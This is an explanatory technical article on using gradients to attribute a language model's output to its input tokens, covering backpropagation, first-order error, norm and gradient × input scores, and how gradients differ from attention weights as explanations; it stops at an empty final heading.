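# Gradients as explanations in language models: what the slope of an output with respect to its input shows, and how it differs from attention

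## Background: embeddings, gradients, attention weights and what counts as an explanation

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a capable model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Which words of the prompt does this prediction depend on, and how much on each? "France" is the obvious candidate. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes from a research group that studies how neural networks work internally, uses the same prompt and adds that "capital" may matter a good deal too.

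Input attribution gives each piece of the input a score for its part in one particular output. Gradients and attention weights have been rival choices for this score. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if the numbers that stand for a word changed slightly. An attention weight is the share a word gets when the model mixes information from different words to compute its output. Researchers can use either to shade the words of a text, and the two pictures look alike although they measure different things. Such pictures are used for questions with real consequences. For instance, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses gradients to map which parts of a clinical prompt pushed a model towards the answer HIGH and which towards LOW, and presents the maps as illustrations rather than as a statistical test.

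### From a prompt to a next word

Most current language models are Transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the variant that generates text from left to right. The prompt about France illustrates how this variant works.

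A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "The capital of France is" might become five tokens, one for each word. The model then looks up each token in a table that has one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row is a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's embedding, and the model learns these numbers during training. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, an embedding had 512 numbers, and the English-German vocabulary held about 37,000 tokens. From here on the model works only with vectors, which makes it possible to use calculus, because we can change a number in the embedding of "France" by one per cent but can't do that to the word itself.

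The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every vector the outputs of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In a left-to-right model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, which began as the embedding of "is". "France" can therefore contribute to the prediction of "Paris" only if attention carries information from its position to the position of "is".

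A last matrix turns this final vector into one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, the raw scores of the candidates. The softmax function converts them into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of candidate $i$. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and 1 for "the". The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities come to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities exactly as they are. Only the differences between logits count, and a logit on its own has no absolute scale.

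### Slopes and gradients

A derivative is a slope. If a function squares its input, its slope at an input of 3 is 6. Moving the input from 3 to 3.01 moves the output from 9 to 9.0601, a change about six times as large as the change in the input.

A function with several inputs has a slope for each one, and the gradient is the list of these slopes. Suppose a function multiplies two numbers, *a* and *b*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the output is 10. Raising only *a* by 0.01 gives 10.05, while raising only *b* by 0.01 gives 10.02. The gradient at this point is therefore (5, 2), and the output is more sensitive to *a* than to *b*. A gradient applies only to the point where it is calculated and can differ elsewhere. If *b* were 0, for example, the slope for *a* would also be 0, because changing *a* would leave the output at 0.

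A language model is a function of the same sort with many more inputs. If a prompt has five tokens and each is represented by 512 numbers, the model has 2,560 input numbers. The gradient of a single output number, such as the logit of "Paris", is a list of 2,560 slopes, of which 512 belong to "France". Calculating them takes little compute, because backpropagation runs the model forwards once and then works backwards through the same steps to get all the slopes. Developers use the same algorithm in training, where they take the slopes of an error measure with respect to the model's internal weights and adjust those weights. For attribution, they take the slopes of the output with respect to the input and leave the weights unchanged.

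To get one score per token, we have to combine its 512 slopes, usually by taking the length of the vector they form (the gradient norm) or by multiplying each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adding the products (gradient × input). We also still need to state exactly what the gradient guarantees about a word's importance, because a slope describes the effect of small changes and deleting a word is a large one.

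### One weight per token

An attention block contains several attention heads, and each head decides afresh how much every position should draw on every other. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each of the five positions, divides by the square root of the key's length (64 numbers in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, hence 8), and puts the five results through a softmax. Out come five attention weights, and the head's output is the sum of the five values, each multiplied by its weight:

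$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose the attention weights for "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is" are 0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 0.65 and 0.10. Each token has exactly one weight, and the weights are positive and sum to one. They also require no extra computation, because the model already calculates them to make its prediction. It is therefore easy to read them as meaning that 65 per cent of the prediction came from "France".

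Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and printed examples in which particular heads seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. But 0.65 is a share inside one head of one layer. Their base model had eight heads in each of the six layers of its encoder alone, so the same token has dozens of such shares. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, raise a more basic problem. An attention weight applies to the vector at a position, and after the first layer that vector may already contain information from other positions. By a middle layer, the vector at "France" can also hold much of "The capital of", and a large weight on it does not distinguish "France" from those earlier words. A gradient taken at the embeddings covers the whole computation from input to output. In 2019, researchers began to dispute openly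 whether attention weights can still serve as explanations. Five years later, Ferrando and colleagues reported that researchers generally regarded the raw weights as unfaithful.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The comparison between gradients and attention depends on the technical meaning of "unfaithful". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. To show why the difference matters, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

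Jacovi and Goldberg's second example, a hypothetical one, shows how easily a test can measure the wrong quality. A system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is incorrect. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would contain no information about which words the model had used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because explanations simplify, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than only deciding between faithful and unfaithful.

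Six years on, researchers still haven't settled how to measure those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, which can disagree. A common one is ablation, which removes or blanks the highly scored tokens and checks whether the model's confidence drops. Sun also compared several forms of highlighting and found a tension between faithfulness and agreement with the words that human annotators had marked. This is a practical reason to keep the two qualities separate, since a map may look convincing because it highlights the words a person would have picked.

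Faithfulness in the full sense concerns the model's whole decision process, and no list of scores could convey that much. Sun writes a token-level explanation as

$$\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

with one number for each of the *n* input tokens and nothing else. It is what Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, call a local explanation, since it concerns the output for one specific input and makes no claim about how the model behaves in general. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts the question behind it as "which input tokens most influenced a given output?" Gradients and attention weights are both candidates for an explanation in this narrow sense: which input tokens a particular output depended on, and how much.

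Such an answer falls well short of an account of the model's reasoning. High scores for "capital" and "France" would not show whether the model combined them to look up a fact or had merely met the phrase many times in training. Scores for single tokens also leave out the relations between tokens. In Sun's fact-checking example about the Rodney King riots, "Rodney" appears both in the claim and in the evidence for it, and the match between the two occurrences supports the claim. A list of scores can mark each occurrence as important but cannot show that they belong together. Bastings and Filippova, who recommend gradient scores and related methods over attention, say that a bag of per-token weights is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

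### From image maps to text

Explaining a single decision by its gradient predates the Transformer. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a two-way classification as the gradient of the predicted probability at the data point. A positive entry means that a small increase in that feature would raise the probability, and the size of the entry measures how strongly. One of their tests used a classifier that distinguished the iris species *versicolor* from two others by their flower measurements. The gradients, taken from a smooth approximation of the classifier, showed that *setosa* differed from *versicolor* by its smaller petals and *virginica* by its larger ones. A ranking of features over the whole data set would have listed petal size as important without showing that it worked in opposite directions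 for the two species.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers. If the score for "dog" were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is very different from a weighted sum, but near any given image a weighted sum approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights. The saliency map marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. To test whether the maps marked the right part of the image, Simonyan and colleagues combined them with a colour-based method for outlining objects and entered a contest in locating objects. With five guesses per image, they failed on 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had learned only from image labels, not object positions. The result is impressive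 for a method that takes so little computation. It is evidence that the maps agree with where people see the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

A year later, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) applied gradients to language in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. They trained a network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones and used its gradients to pick out the sentences that mattered. Words have no numerical value as pixels do, so they took the derivative with respect to the choice of word. This derivative is the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient at that embedding, a formula later called gradient × input. To test the method, they gave the extracted sentences to a separate, much simpler classifier. Its accuracy was 83.04% on full reviews, 82.84% on the top fifth of the sentences and 73.20% on a random fifth.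 The gradients had clearly found informative sentences, but the test could not establish that the original network had relied on them, because it measured the accuracy of a different classifier.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) computed the slope of the output with respect to each number in each word embedding and displayed the absolute values as heat maps. They compared three recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word. For "I hate the movie", "hate" stood out in all three maps. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's high scores fell almost entirely on the second clause. This network rated the whole sentence as very negative, but when given the second clause alone, it classified that clause as positive with high confidence. The negative rating must therefore have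 come from the words with low scores. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate what each word contributes, and may not be adequate where the network is strongly non-linear.

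## What the gradient guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

A gradient can be calculated correctly and still give low scores to the words that led to a prediction, as happened with the film sentence that Li and colleagues tested. A correct gradient guarantees something narrower than importance in the everyday sense, as the calculation shows.

### One backward pass

Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus. If a number *x* affects a number *h*, and *h* affects the output, then the slope of the output with respect to *x* is the slope of *h* with respect to *x* times the slope of the output with respect to *h*. If *x* affects the output by several routes, the total slope is the sum of the products for each route.

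Take a toy network with two tokens, each with an embedding of just one number: $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. A middle layer computes $h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 = 4$ and $h_2 = x_1 x_2 = 2$. The output is the logit $z = 3h_1 - h_2 = 10$. The backward pass starts at this output. The slope of $z$ is 3 with respect to $h_1$ and −1 with respect to $h_2$. The algorithm then takes one more step back, to the embeddings:

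$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_1} = 3 \times 2 + (-1) \times 2 = 4, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_2} = 3 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1 = 2$$

Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.01 does move the logit from 10 to 10.04. The slopes 3 and −1 appear in both calculations, so the algorithm computes them once and uses them for both tokens. Because of this sharing, a single pass is enough for a prompt of any length.

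A Transformer has many more steps and routes. "France" can affect the logit of "Paris" through any attention head in any layer and through the feed-forward networks, and the gradient at its embedding adds up all of these routes. Computing the gradient is still fast. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed one example on a single graphics card and measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. The backward pass was shorter because they skipped the slopes for the model's weights, which only training needs. However, each backward pass gives the slopes of only one output number, so Liu and colleagues would have needed a separate pass for every number in the model's final vector.

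### What a slope predicts

Write $x$ for all the input numbers together, $\delta$ for a change to them and $\nabla f(x)$ for the gradient. The first-order expansion of the output $f$ is

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \text{error}$$

The middle term multiplies each slope by the change in its number and adds up the results. Everything the gradient predicts about the output is in that term, so its reliability depends on the size of the error. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, write out the error for a language model, on the assumption that the function is smooth, and derive a limit for it:

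$$|\text{error}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the length of the step and $\beta$ is the greatest curvature along it, meaning the fastest rate at which the slope changes. Halving the step halves the predicted change but cuts the limit on the error to about a quarter, so the prediction becomes more accurate relative to the predicted change as the step shrinks. If the function is linear, the curvature is zero and the prediction is exact for a step of any length.

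The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, shows how quickly the error in the gradient's prediction can grow. When only two tokens are possible, the softmax reduces to this function, with $z$ as the lead of one logit over the other. At a lead of 4, the probability of the leading token is 0.982 and the slope is 0.0177. If the lead drops by 0.1, the gradient predicts a change of −0.0018, and the true change is −0.0019. If deleting a word removes the whole lead of 4, the gradient predicts a change of −0.071, to about 0.91, but the probability actually falls by 0.482, to 0.5. The curve is nearly flat at 4 and much steeper at smaller leads, and the slope at 4 doesn't reflect the steeper part. Including the curvature at 4 improves the prediction only to −0.207.

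Zhao and colleagues measured the error of the first-order prediction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, while it worked through school mathematics problems. They wanted to find out which words in its written reasoning the model could do without. At one layer at a time, they shrank the internal vector of one reasoning token by a chosen fraction and compared the fall in the answer's log-probability with the prediction. Among the quarter of cases with the largest effects, the median fall stayed within roughly 10 per cent of the prediction. They also ranked tokens by the first-order estimate and by the measured effect of setting the vectors to zero. The top 30 per cent of the two rankings overlapped by 72 per cent, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance.

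These results are better than the sigmoid example would suggest. But the 10 per cent figure comes from only eight chains of reasoning, and a median can hide large errors on individual tokens. The vectors were also internal to the model, whereas a change to an embedding passes through every layer, so curvature has more room to build up.

### An argument for a partial guarantee

These facts support an argument that gradients guarantee at least part of an explanation. It has four premises:

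1. A gradient taken at the embeddings covers every route by which a token can affect the output.
2. It predicts the effect of a change exactly if the model is linear, and as closely as we like in any smooth model if the change is small enough.
3. If the gradient at a token is not zero, the output depends on that token's embedding. If the output never depends on the embedding, the gradient there is always zero.
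4. An explanation, in the narrow sense of input attribution, states which tokens an output depended on and how much.

A correctly calculated gradient therefore provides a true part of the explanation. It shows that the output depends on certain embeddings and how fast the output changes with each of them at this particular input.

Several papers each make only part of this argument. Bastings and Filippova point out that input saliency methods, their term for gradient scores and related methods, typically cover the entire path from the embeddings to the output. But a researcher can choose to exclude part of that path, as Jain and Wallace (2019) did in *Attention is not Explanation*. They blocked the gradient from flowing through the attention weights, so their slopes describe how the prediction would change if those weights stayed fixed. The slopes omit any effect a word has by redirecting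 attention.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) explains why a deep network's own coefficients cannot serve as scores for the input. The first layer's coefficients cover only the first step of the computation, and later layers' coefficients apply to quantities that people can't interpret. The gradient instead gives one coefficient per input number, as in the weighted sum that Simonyan and colleagues used for images. If the network were linear, these would be its true coefficients.

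Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, give much the same reasons for the good reputation of gradients: they depend on all of the model's parameters, are "completely faithful" for a linear model, and closely approximate any model near an input. Wang and colleagues then challenge that reputation by showing that a developer can build a model with misleading gradients. Jain and Wallace are similarly guarded. They describe gradients, along with the effect of leaving a word out, as measures of importance "with known semantics", but in the same sentence call them insufficient for interpreting a neural model. Both claims can be true, because we can know exactly what a number means and still need more than that number to interpret the model.

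The dependence test in the third premise needs no experiment. If the output did not depend on the embedding of "France", changing any of its 512 numbers would leave the output unchanged, and all 512 slopes would be zero. So if even one slope is not zero, the output depends on the embedding. This is a causal statement about the model, because it means that some small change to this vector alone would change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires every attribution method to give a score of zero to any variable on which the function does not depend, which is the other half of the premise. Gradients meet this requirement automatically. In a left-to-right model, for example, the vector at "of" cannot draw on "France" or "is", which come later, so any output computed at "of" has a gradient of exactly zero at both words.

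The test is sound, but in practice it seldom distinguishes between tokens. A softmax never gives an attention weight of exactly zero, so every earlier token has some path to the output, and almost all of them have a nonzero gradient, including "The" in "The capital of France is". To find out which words mattered, a user has to compare the sizes of the gradients, which are only guaranteed to describe how the output responds to small changes in the input.

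### A zero gradient does not prove independence

A nonzero gradient shows that the output depends on an input, but a zero gradient does not rule dependence out. If a function multiplies *a* by *b* and *b* is 0, the slope for *a* is zero, even though the function depends on *a* whenever *b* is not 0. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a one-unit network where the same problem occurs with a single input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although lowering the input to 0 would lower the output to 0.

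Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, make the same point about language models: the slope of the next token's log-probability with respect to an input number can be zero even though a larger change to that number would alter the prediction. Exact zeros are rare in a model of this size. Near-zero slopes, such as the sigmoid's at 4, are a more common problem. A low score on a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that a word did not matter. Averaging gradients along a path to a reference input is one attempt to fix this.

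### Text changes by whole tokens

The first-order expansion assumes that the input can move by any amount in any direction, but text can only change from one token to another. Replacing "France" with "Spain" moves the embedding from one row of the model's embedding table to another, and the points between the two rows do not correspond to any word. A small step from "France" usually leads to a vector that the model has never received as input. The gradient accurately describes the model's behaviour at such points, but no text prompt can produce them.

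We can still use the gradient to estimate the effect of a real swap. If $e$ is the embedding of the present token and $e'$ that of its replacement, the step is $e' - e$, and the estimated change in the output is

$$\Delta f \approx (e' - e)\cdot\nabla_{e} f$$

In 2018, Ebrahimi and colleagues used this estimate in HotFlip, a method for finding word swaps that fool a classifier. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose changes to a model's written reasoning that will make the text less useful for training a rival model.

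The estimate takes very little compute. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains how a single backward pass covers every possible swap. Looking up a token's row in the embedding table is equivalent to multiplying the table by a list with a 1 at that token and a 0 everywhere else. The gradient with respect to this list has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, equal to the dot product of that token's embedding with $\nabla_e f$. For five positions and a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, one pass yields 185,000 estimates.

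The estimate can be poor when the step is long, because the limit on its error grows with the square of the distance between $e$ and $e'$, and nothing in a model's design keeps the rows of its embedding table close together. Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, while searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature. They studied 50 such features. For prompts at various stages of the search, they tried 64 swaps from among the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest, and 64 more drawn from the model's own next-token predictions without using the gradient. They ran the model on each candidate to see which swaps increased the activation.

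Within the gradient's top 1,024, swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so a higher rank hardly raised the chance of an improvement, though the biggest improvements clustered near the top. Among the swaps drawn without the gradient, many that helped had middling ranks, and some ranked near the bottom. The tokens at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting marks, which the estimate systematically undervalued. Tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary did better, on the whole, if the gradient ranked them well. The estimate is therefore informative but quite noisy.

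This was probably a hard test, because some of the features respond to only a handful of tokens and the activation can jump when the right one appears. Cardoso and colleagues compare the search to finding a needle in a haystack. The probability of a next word may change more smoothly. Even so, an approximation that is good for one kind of step may be poor for another. Zhao and colleagues measured the 10 per cent error when shrinking a vector towards zero at a single layer, whereas a swap also changes the vector's direction and sends the change through the whole model.

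Researchers who need reliable swaps therefore test them by running the model. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how changes to the input spread through a model's layers, uses the gradient only to shortlist the 50 tokens with the largest estimated effect at each chosen position. It then runs the model on the shortlisted replacements to measure their actual effects. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses no gradients. It replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, samples responses to both versions of the prompt, and tests whether the two sets of responses differ. This comes close to measuring the effect of the smallest possible change in real text, but it requires many runs of the model for every token.

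### No interactions and no mechanism

A gradient has one slope for each input number and none for pairs of numbers, so it leaves out interactions between inputs. In the toy network with two tokens, the gradient predicts that changing $x_1$ from 1 to 3 will raise the logit by 4 × 2 = 8, and that changing $x_2$ from 2 to 5 will raise it by 2 × 3 = 6. Both predictions are correct when only one input changes. If both change together, the gradient predicts a rise of 14, but the logit rises by only 8. The difference of 6 comes from $h_2$, which multiplies the two inputs. Separate scores for each token can't show this effect because it occurs only when both inputs change.

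Language has many such combinations. In "not good", the effect of "good" depends on "not". The information about pairs is in the second derivatives, which measure how the slope for one input changes when another input moves. The Hessian is the complete table of these derivatives, with an entry for every pair of input numbers. For five tokens with 512 numbers each, it has about 6.6 million entries, compared with 2,560 in the gradient.

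Pramanik and colleagues built HETA to bring this information into token scores. They consider the full Hessian too large to compute for realistic inputs, so they estimate parts of it with random vectors. In their tests on four language models, HETA placed more of its score on the sentences containing the answer to a question than nine other methods did, including integrated gradients. But HETA also uses attention weights and the measured effect of masking each token, so its lead does not show how much the second derivatives contributed. Pramanik and colleagues present the curvature term as a way to capture interactions, but it pairs each token's numbers only with one another and omits the Hessian entries that link "not" to "good". Accounting for curvature may well improve the score of a single token over a long step, but showing how two tokens work together requires a score for the pair.

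The gradient also doesn't show how a model computes its output. By the chain rule, it depends only on how the output varies with the input, however the network arranges the steps in between. If one model looks up the capital of a country and another has memorised the whole phrase, but they give identical outputs for every possible input, their gradients are identical too, and no gradient map can distinguish them. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and consider it desirable, because two training runs can produce different weights for the same function, and they think the explanation should not change as a result. Liu and colleagues list the same property as a limitation of their gradient scores, under the name "architecture-blindness", because it restricts what the scores can reveal about a model's inner workings. Invariance is a strength when the question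 is which words the output depends on, but finding out how the model got from those words to its answer requires other tools.

### Does a small change answer the right question?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises a more basic objection to gradient scores. A gradient measures the response to an infinitely small change, while a person who asks whether a word mattered usually wants to know what would happen without it. The paper therefore defines a token's score as the logit with the token present minus the logit with it absent. A gradient can stand in for this difference only if the model is close to linear all the way from the token's absence to its presence. Ordinary training does not encourage this, and a user of a finished model may have no way to check.

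The paper's test of faithfulness makes the objection precise by requiring an attribution to predict, within a stated tolerance, the change that an intervention causes. With a tolerance of 0.01, the gradient of the sigmoid at 4 passes for a step of −0.1 but fails badly for a step of −4. The objection is sound against a common reading of gradient maps, in which a dark word is one whose removal would change the answer. The mathematics does not support that reading, and experiments would have to test whether it holds in practice.

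It does not refute the argument for a partial guarantee, because a partial answer can still be true. That the output depends on "France", and is four times as sensitive to small changes there as at "capital", would both be facts about the model even if deleting either word had a quite different effect. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, acknowledge that truth has several definitions for importance scores. They say many of these share the common idea that an input is important if a small change to it causes a large change in the output. Their own tests use a different definition, under which masking the important tokens must hurt the model more than masking random ones, so a score can be true under the first definition and false under theirs.

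Deleting a word to test its effect on the output can leave a sentence that no one would write, and setting its embedding to zero gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. The change in the output may then reflect the unfamiliar input more than the role of the word. Lecture slides from UT Austin introduce gradients as a way around this problem, because they show what a change does "locally right around the data point". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that the usual replacements for a missing word, such as zero vectors and random tokens, are unreliable for this reason. It trains the model from the start on text with masked tokens, so that a missing word becomes a familiar input. Madsen and colleagues also use masking, but later, when they fine-tune an existing model on batches in which half of the examples have a random share of their tokens masked,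 anywhere from none to all.

Most language models have had no such training. For these models, the gradient is exact only for changes too small to occur in text, while removing a word measures its effect directly but may give the model input unlike its training data. Users can compare the two methods. Removing each word in turn from a prompt of *n* tokens takes *n* + 1 forward passes, as Bastings and Filippova note, and checking only the words that the gradient ranks highest takes far fewer. However, this shortlist can miss a word that affects the output if its gradient happens to be close to zero.

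## Turning a gradient vector into one score per token

Listing the words with the largest gradients requires one number per word, but in GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019, every token has 1,600 slopes. Researchers reduce these to a single score in several ways, each of which measures something different.

### Four reductions

Let $e$ be a token's embedding, $g$ the gradient of the output with respect to it, and $d$ the number of entries in each. The table below lists four ways to reduce $g$ to one score, as defined in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024). Its last two columns show the scores for two toy tokens with $d = 2$. Token A has $e = (2, 1)$ and $g = (3, -4)$, and token B has $e = (3, -0.5)$ and $g = (0, 6)$.

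| Score | Formula | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_k$ | What is the average slope over the embedding's numbers? | −0.5 | 3 |
| L1 norm | $\sum_k \lvert g_k \rvert$ | If each number may move by up to ε, what is the largest first-order change in the output, divided by ε? | 7 | 6 |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$ | If the whole vector may move a distance ε in any direction, what is the largest first-order change, divided by ε? | 5 | 6 |
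| Gradient × input | $\sum_k g_k e_k$ | How much of the output would be lost, to first order, if the embedding shrank to zero? | 2 | −3 |

Researchers who write "gradient norm" usually mean the L2 norm. To prove that it answers the question in the table, let $\delta$ be a step of length $\varepsilon$ and $\theta$ the angle between the step and the gradient:

$$g\cdot\delta = \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta \le \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert, \quad\text{because } \cos\theta \le 1$$

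$$g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert \quad\text{if } \delta = \varepsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert$$

The first line shows that no step of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the output by more than $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$ to first order. The second line shows that a step along the gradient reaches this limit. For token A, a step of length 0.01 in that direction raises the output by 0.05.

The L1 norm corresponds to a different set of changes, in which each number can move by up to ε independently of the others. The output rises most if the numbers with positive slopes go up and those with negative slopes go down, so that all the effects add. For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is larger when a token's sensitivity is spread over many numbers than when it is concentrated in a few. It can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times the L2 norm, which is a factor of 40 in GPT-2 XL, so two tokens with equal L2 norms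 could have very different L1 norms.

The mean is harder to justify. Multiplied by $d$, it gives the rate at which the output changes when all the embedding's numbers rise by the same amount, and that direction has no particular connection with the word. Positive and negative slopes also cancel. In GPT-2 they cancel completely, because the model subtracts the average from every vector before a layer uses it. Raising all the numbers equally therefore has no effect, and the mean is zero for every token apart from rounding error.

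Gradient × input comes from the first-order expansion with the step $\delta = -e$, which takes the embedding to zero. The predicted drop in the output is $g\cdot e$. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing the inner workings of language models, gives this derivation and describes the step as a common stand-in for removal. The step is as long as the embedding, so this estimate can be much less accurate than the small-step predictions behind the gradient norms.

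### Sensitivity and saliency

Bastings and Filippova call the gradient a measure of sensitivity and gradient × input a measure of saliency, a distinction they take from *Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2019). Sensitivity is how much a change in the input changes the output. Saliency is the effect of the actual input on the prediction. The terms are easy to confuse because the "saliency maps" that Simonyan and colleagues introduced for images show the size of the gradient, and so measure sensitivity.

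*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by the same group, illustrates the difference with an investment example. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are the right scores for deciding what to change, and they show that any extra dollar should go into the second investment. But suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Multiplying each slope by the amount invested shows that the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. These products are the right scores for explaining where the total came from, and Ancona and colleagues argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want them.

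In this example the products add up to the output because the model is linear. In a nonlinear model they may not. Take the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$, where each input stands for a token with a one-number embedding. The output is 0.2 and the gradient is (2, 0.1), so the output is twenty times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Gradient × input still gives both tokens the same score, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the first and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the second. Each score correctly measures how much the output would fall if that input alone were set to zero, but the two scores add up to 0.4, twice the output.

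No other pair of scores could avoid this problem. Both scores must be 0.2 to predict the effect of removing either token alone, but they must sum to 0.2 to predict the effect of removing both. Integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a path from a reference input, gives each token 0.1 if the reference is zero, so its scores have the right sum but understate the effect of removing either token alone. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that gradient × input and four related methods, including integrated gradients, can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

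### Signs and rankings

Some words count against a prediction, as "dull" may in a review that a model classifies as favourable. A gradient's norm can't show this because it is never negative. A small step along the gradient raises the output, and the opposite step lowers it by the same amount to first order, but the norm gives only the size of the change.

Gradient × input has a sign because it refers to one specific step, shrinking the token's embedding to zero. Token B in the table scores −3, so this step would raise the output by about 3 if the first-order estimate held. The L2 norm also ranks B above A, but it doesn't show that B lowers the output. The L1 norm ranks A first.

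Lopardo and colleagues show a similar disagreement on a real sentence that a model had classified by sentiment. The word "questionable" was highly significant under all the gradient scores, but only gradient × input gave it a negative score. The mean can also be negative, but its sign reflects the effect of raising all the numbers in the embedding together, which doesn't show whether the word supports the prediction. LIME, which blanks out random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, also gave the word a negative contribution. Since LIME uses no gradients, this is some independent support for the sign, though only for one word in one sentence.

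The two kinds of score can rank tokens differently even if we ignore signs, as the formula for the dot product makes clear:

$$g\cdot e = \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the embedding. A token with a modest gradient can get a high score if its embedding is long or points in nearly the same direction as the gradient. The score can also be zero when the gradient is large. If token A's embedding were (4, 3) instead of (2, 1), the product would be 12 − 12 = 0, although the norm of the gradient would still be 5. The output would be highly sensitive to some changes in that token's embedding, but not to shrinking it.

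The sign of a score may be unreliable in large models. Ancona and colleagues compared attribution scores from several networks with the measured effects of removing sets of inputs. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign of the effect with low accuracy. A language model is a different kind of network, but it is also deep and non-linear, so it is better to check a negative score on a single token than to treat it as a finding.

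### Where zero lies

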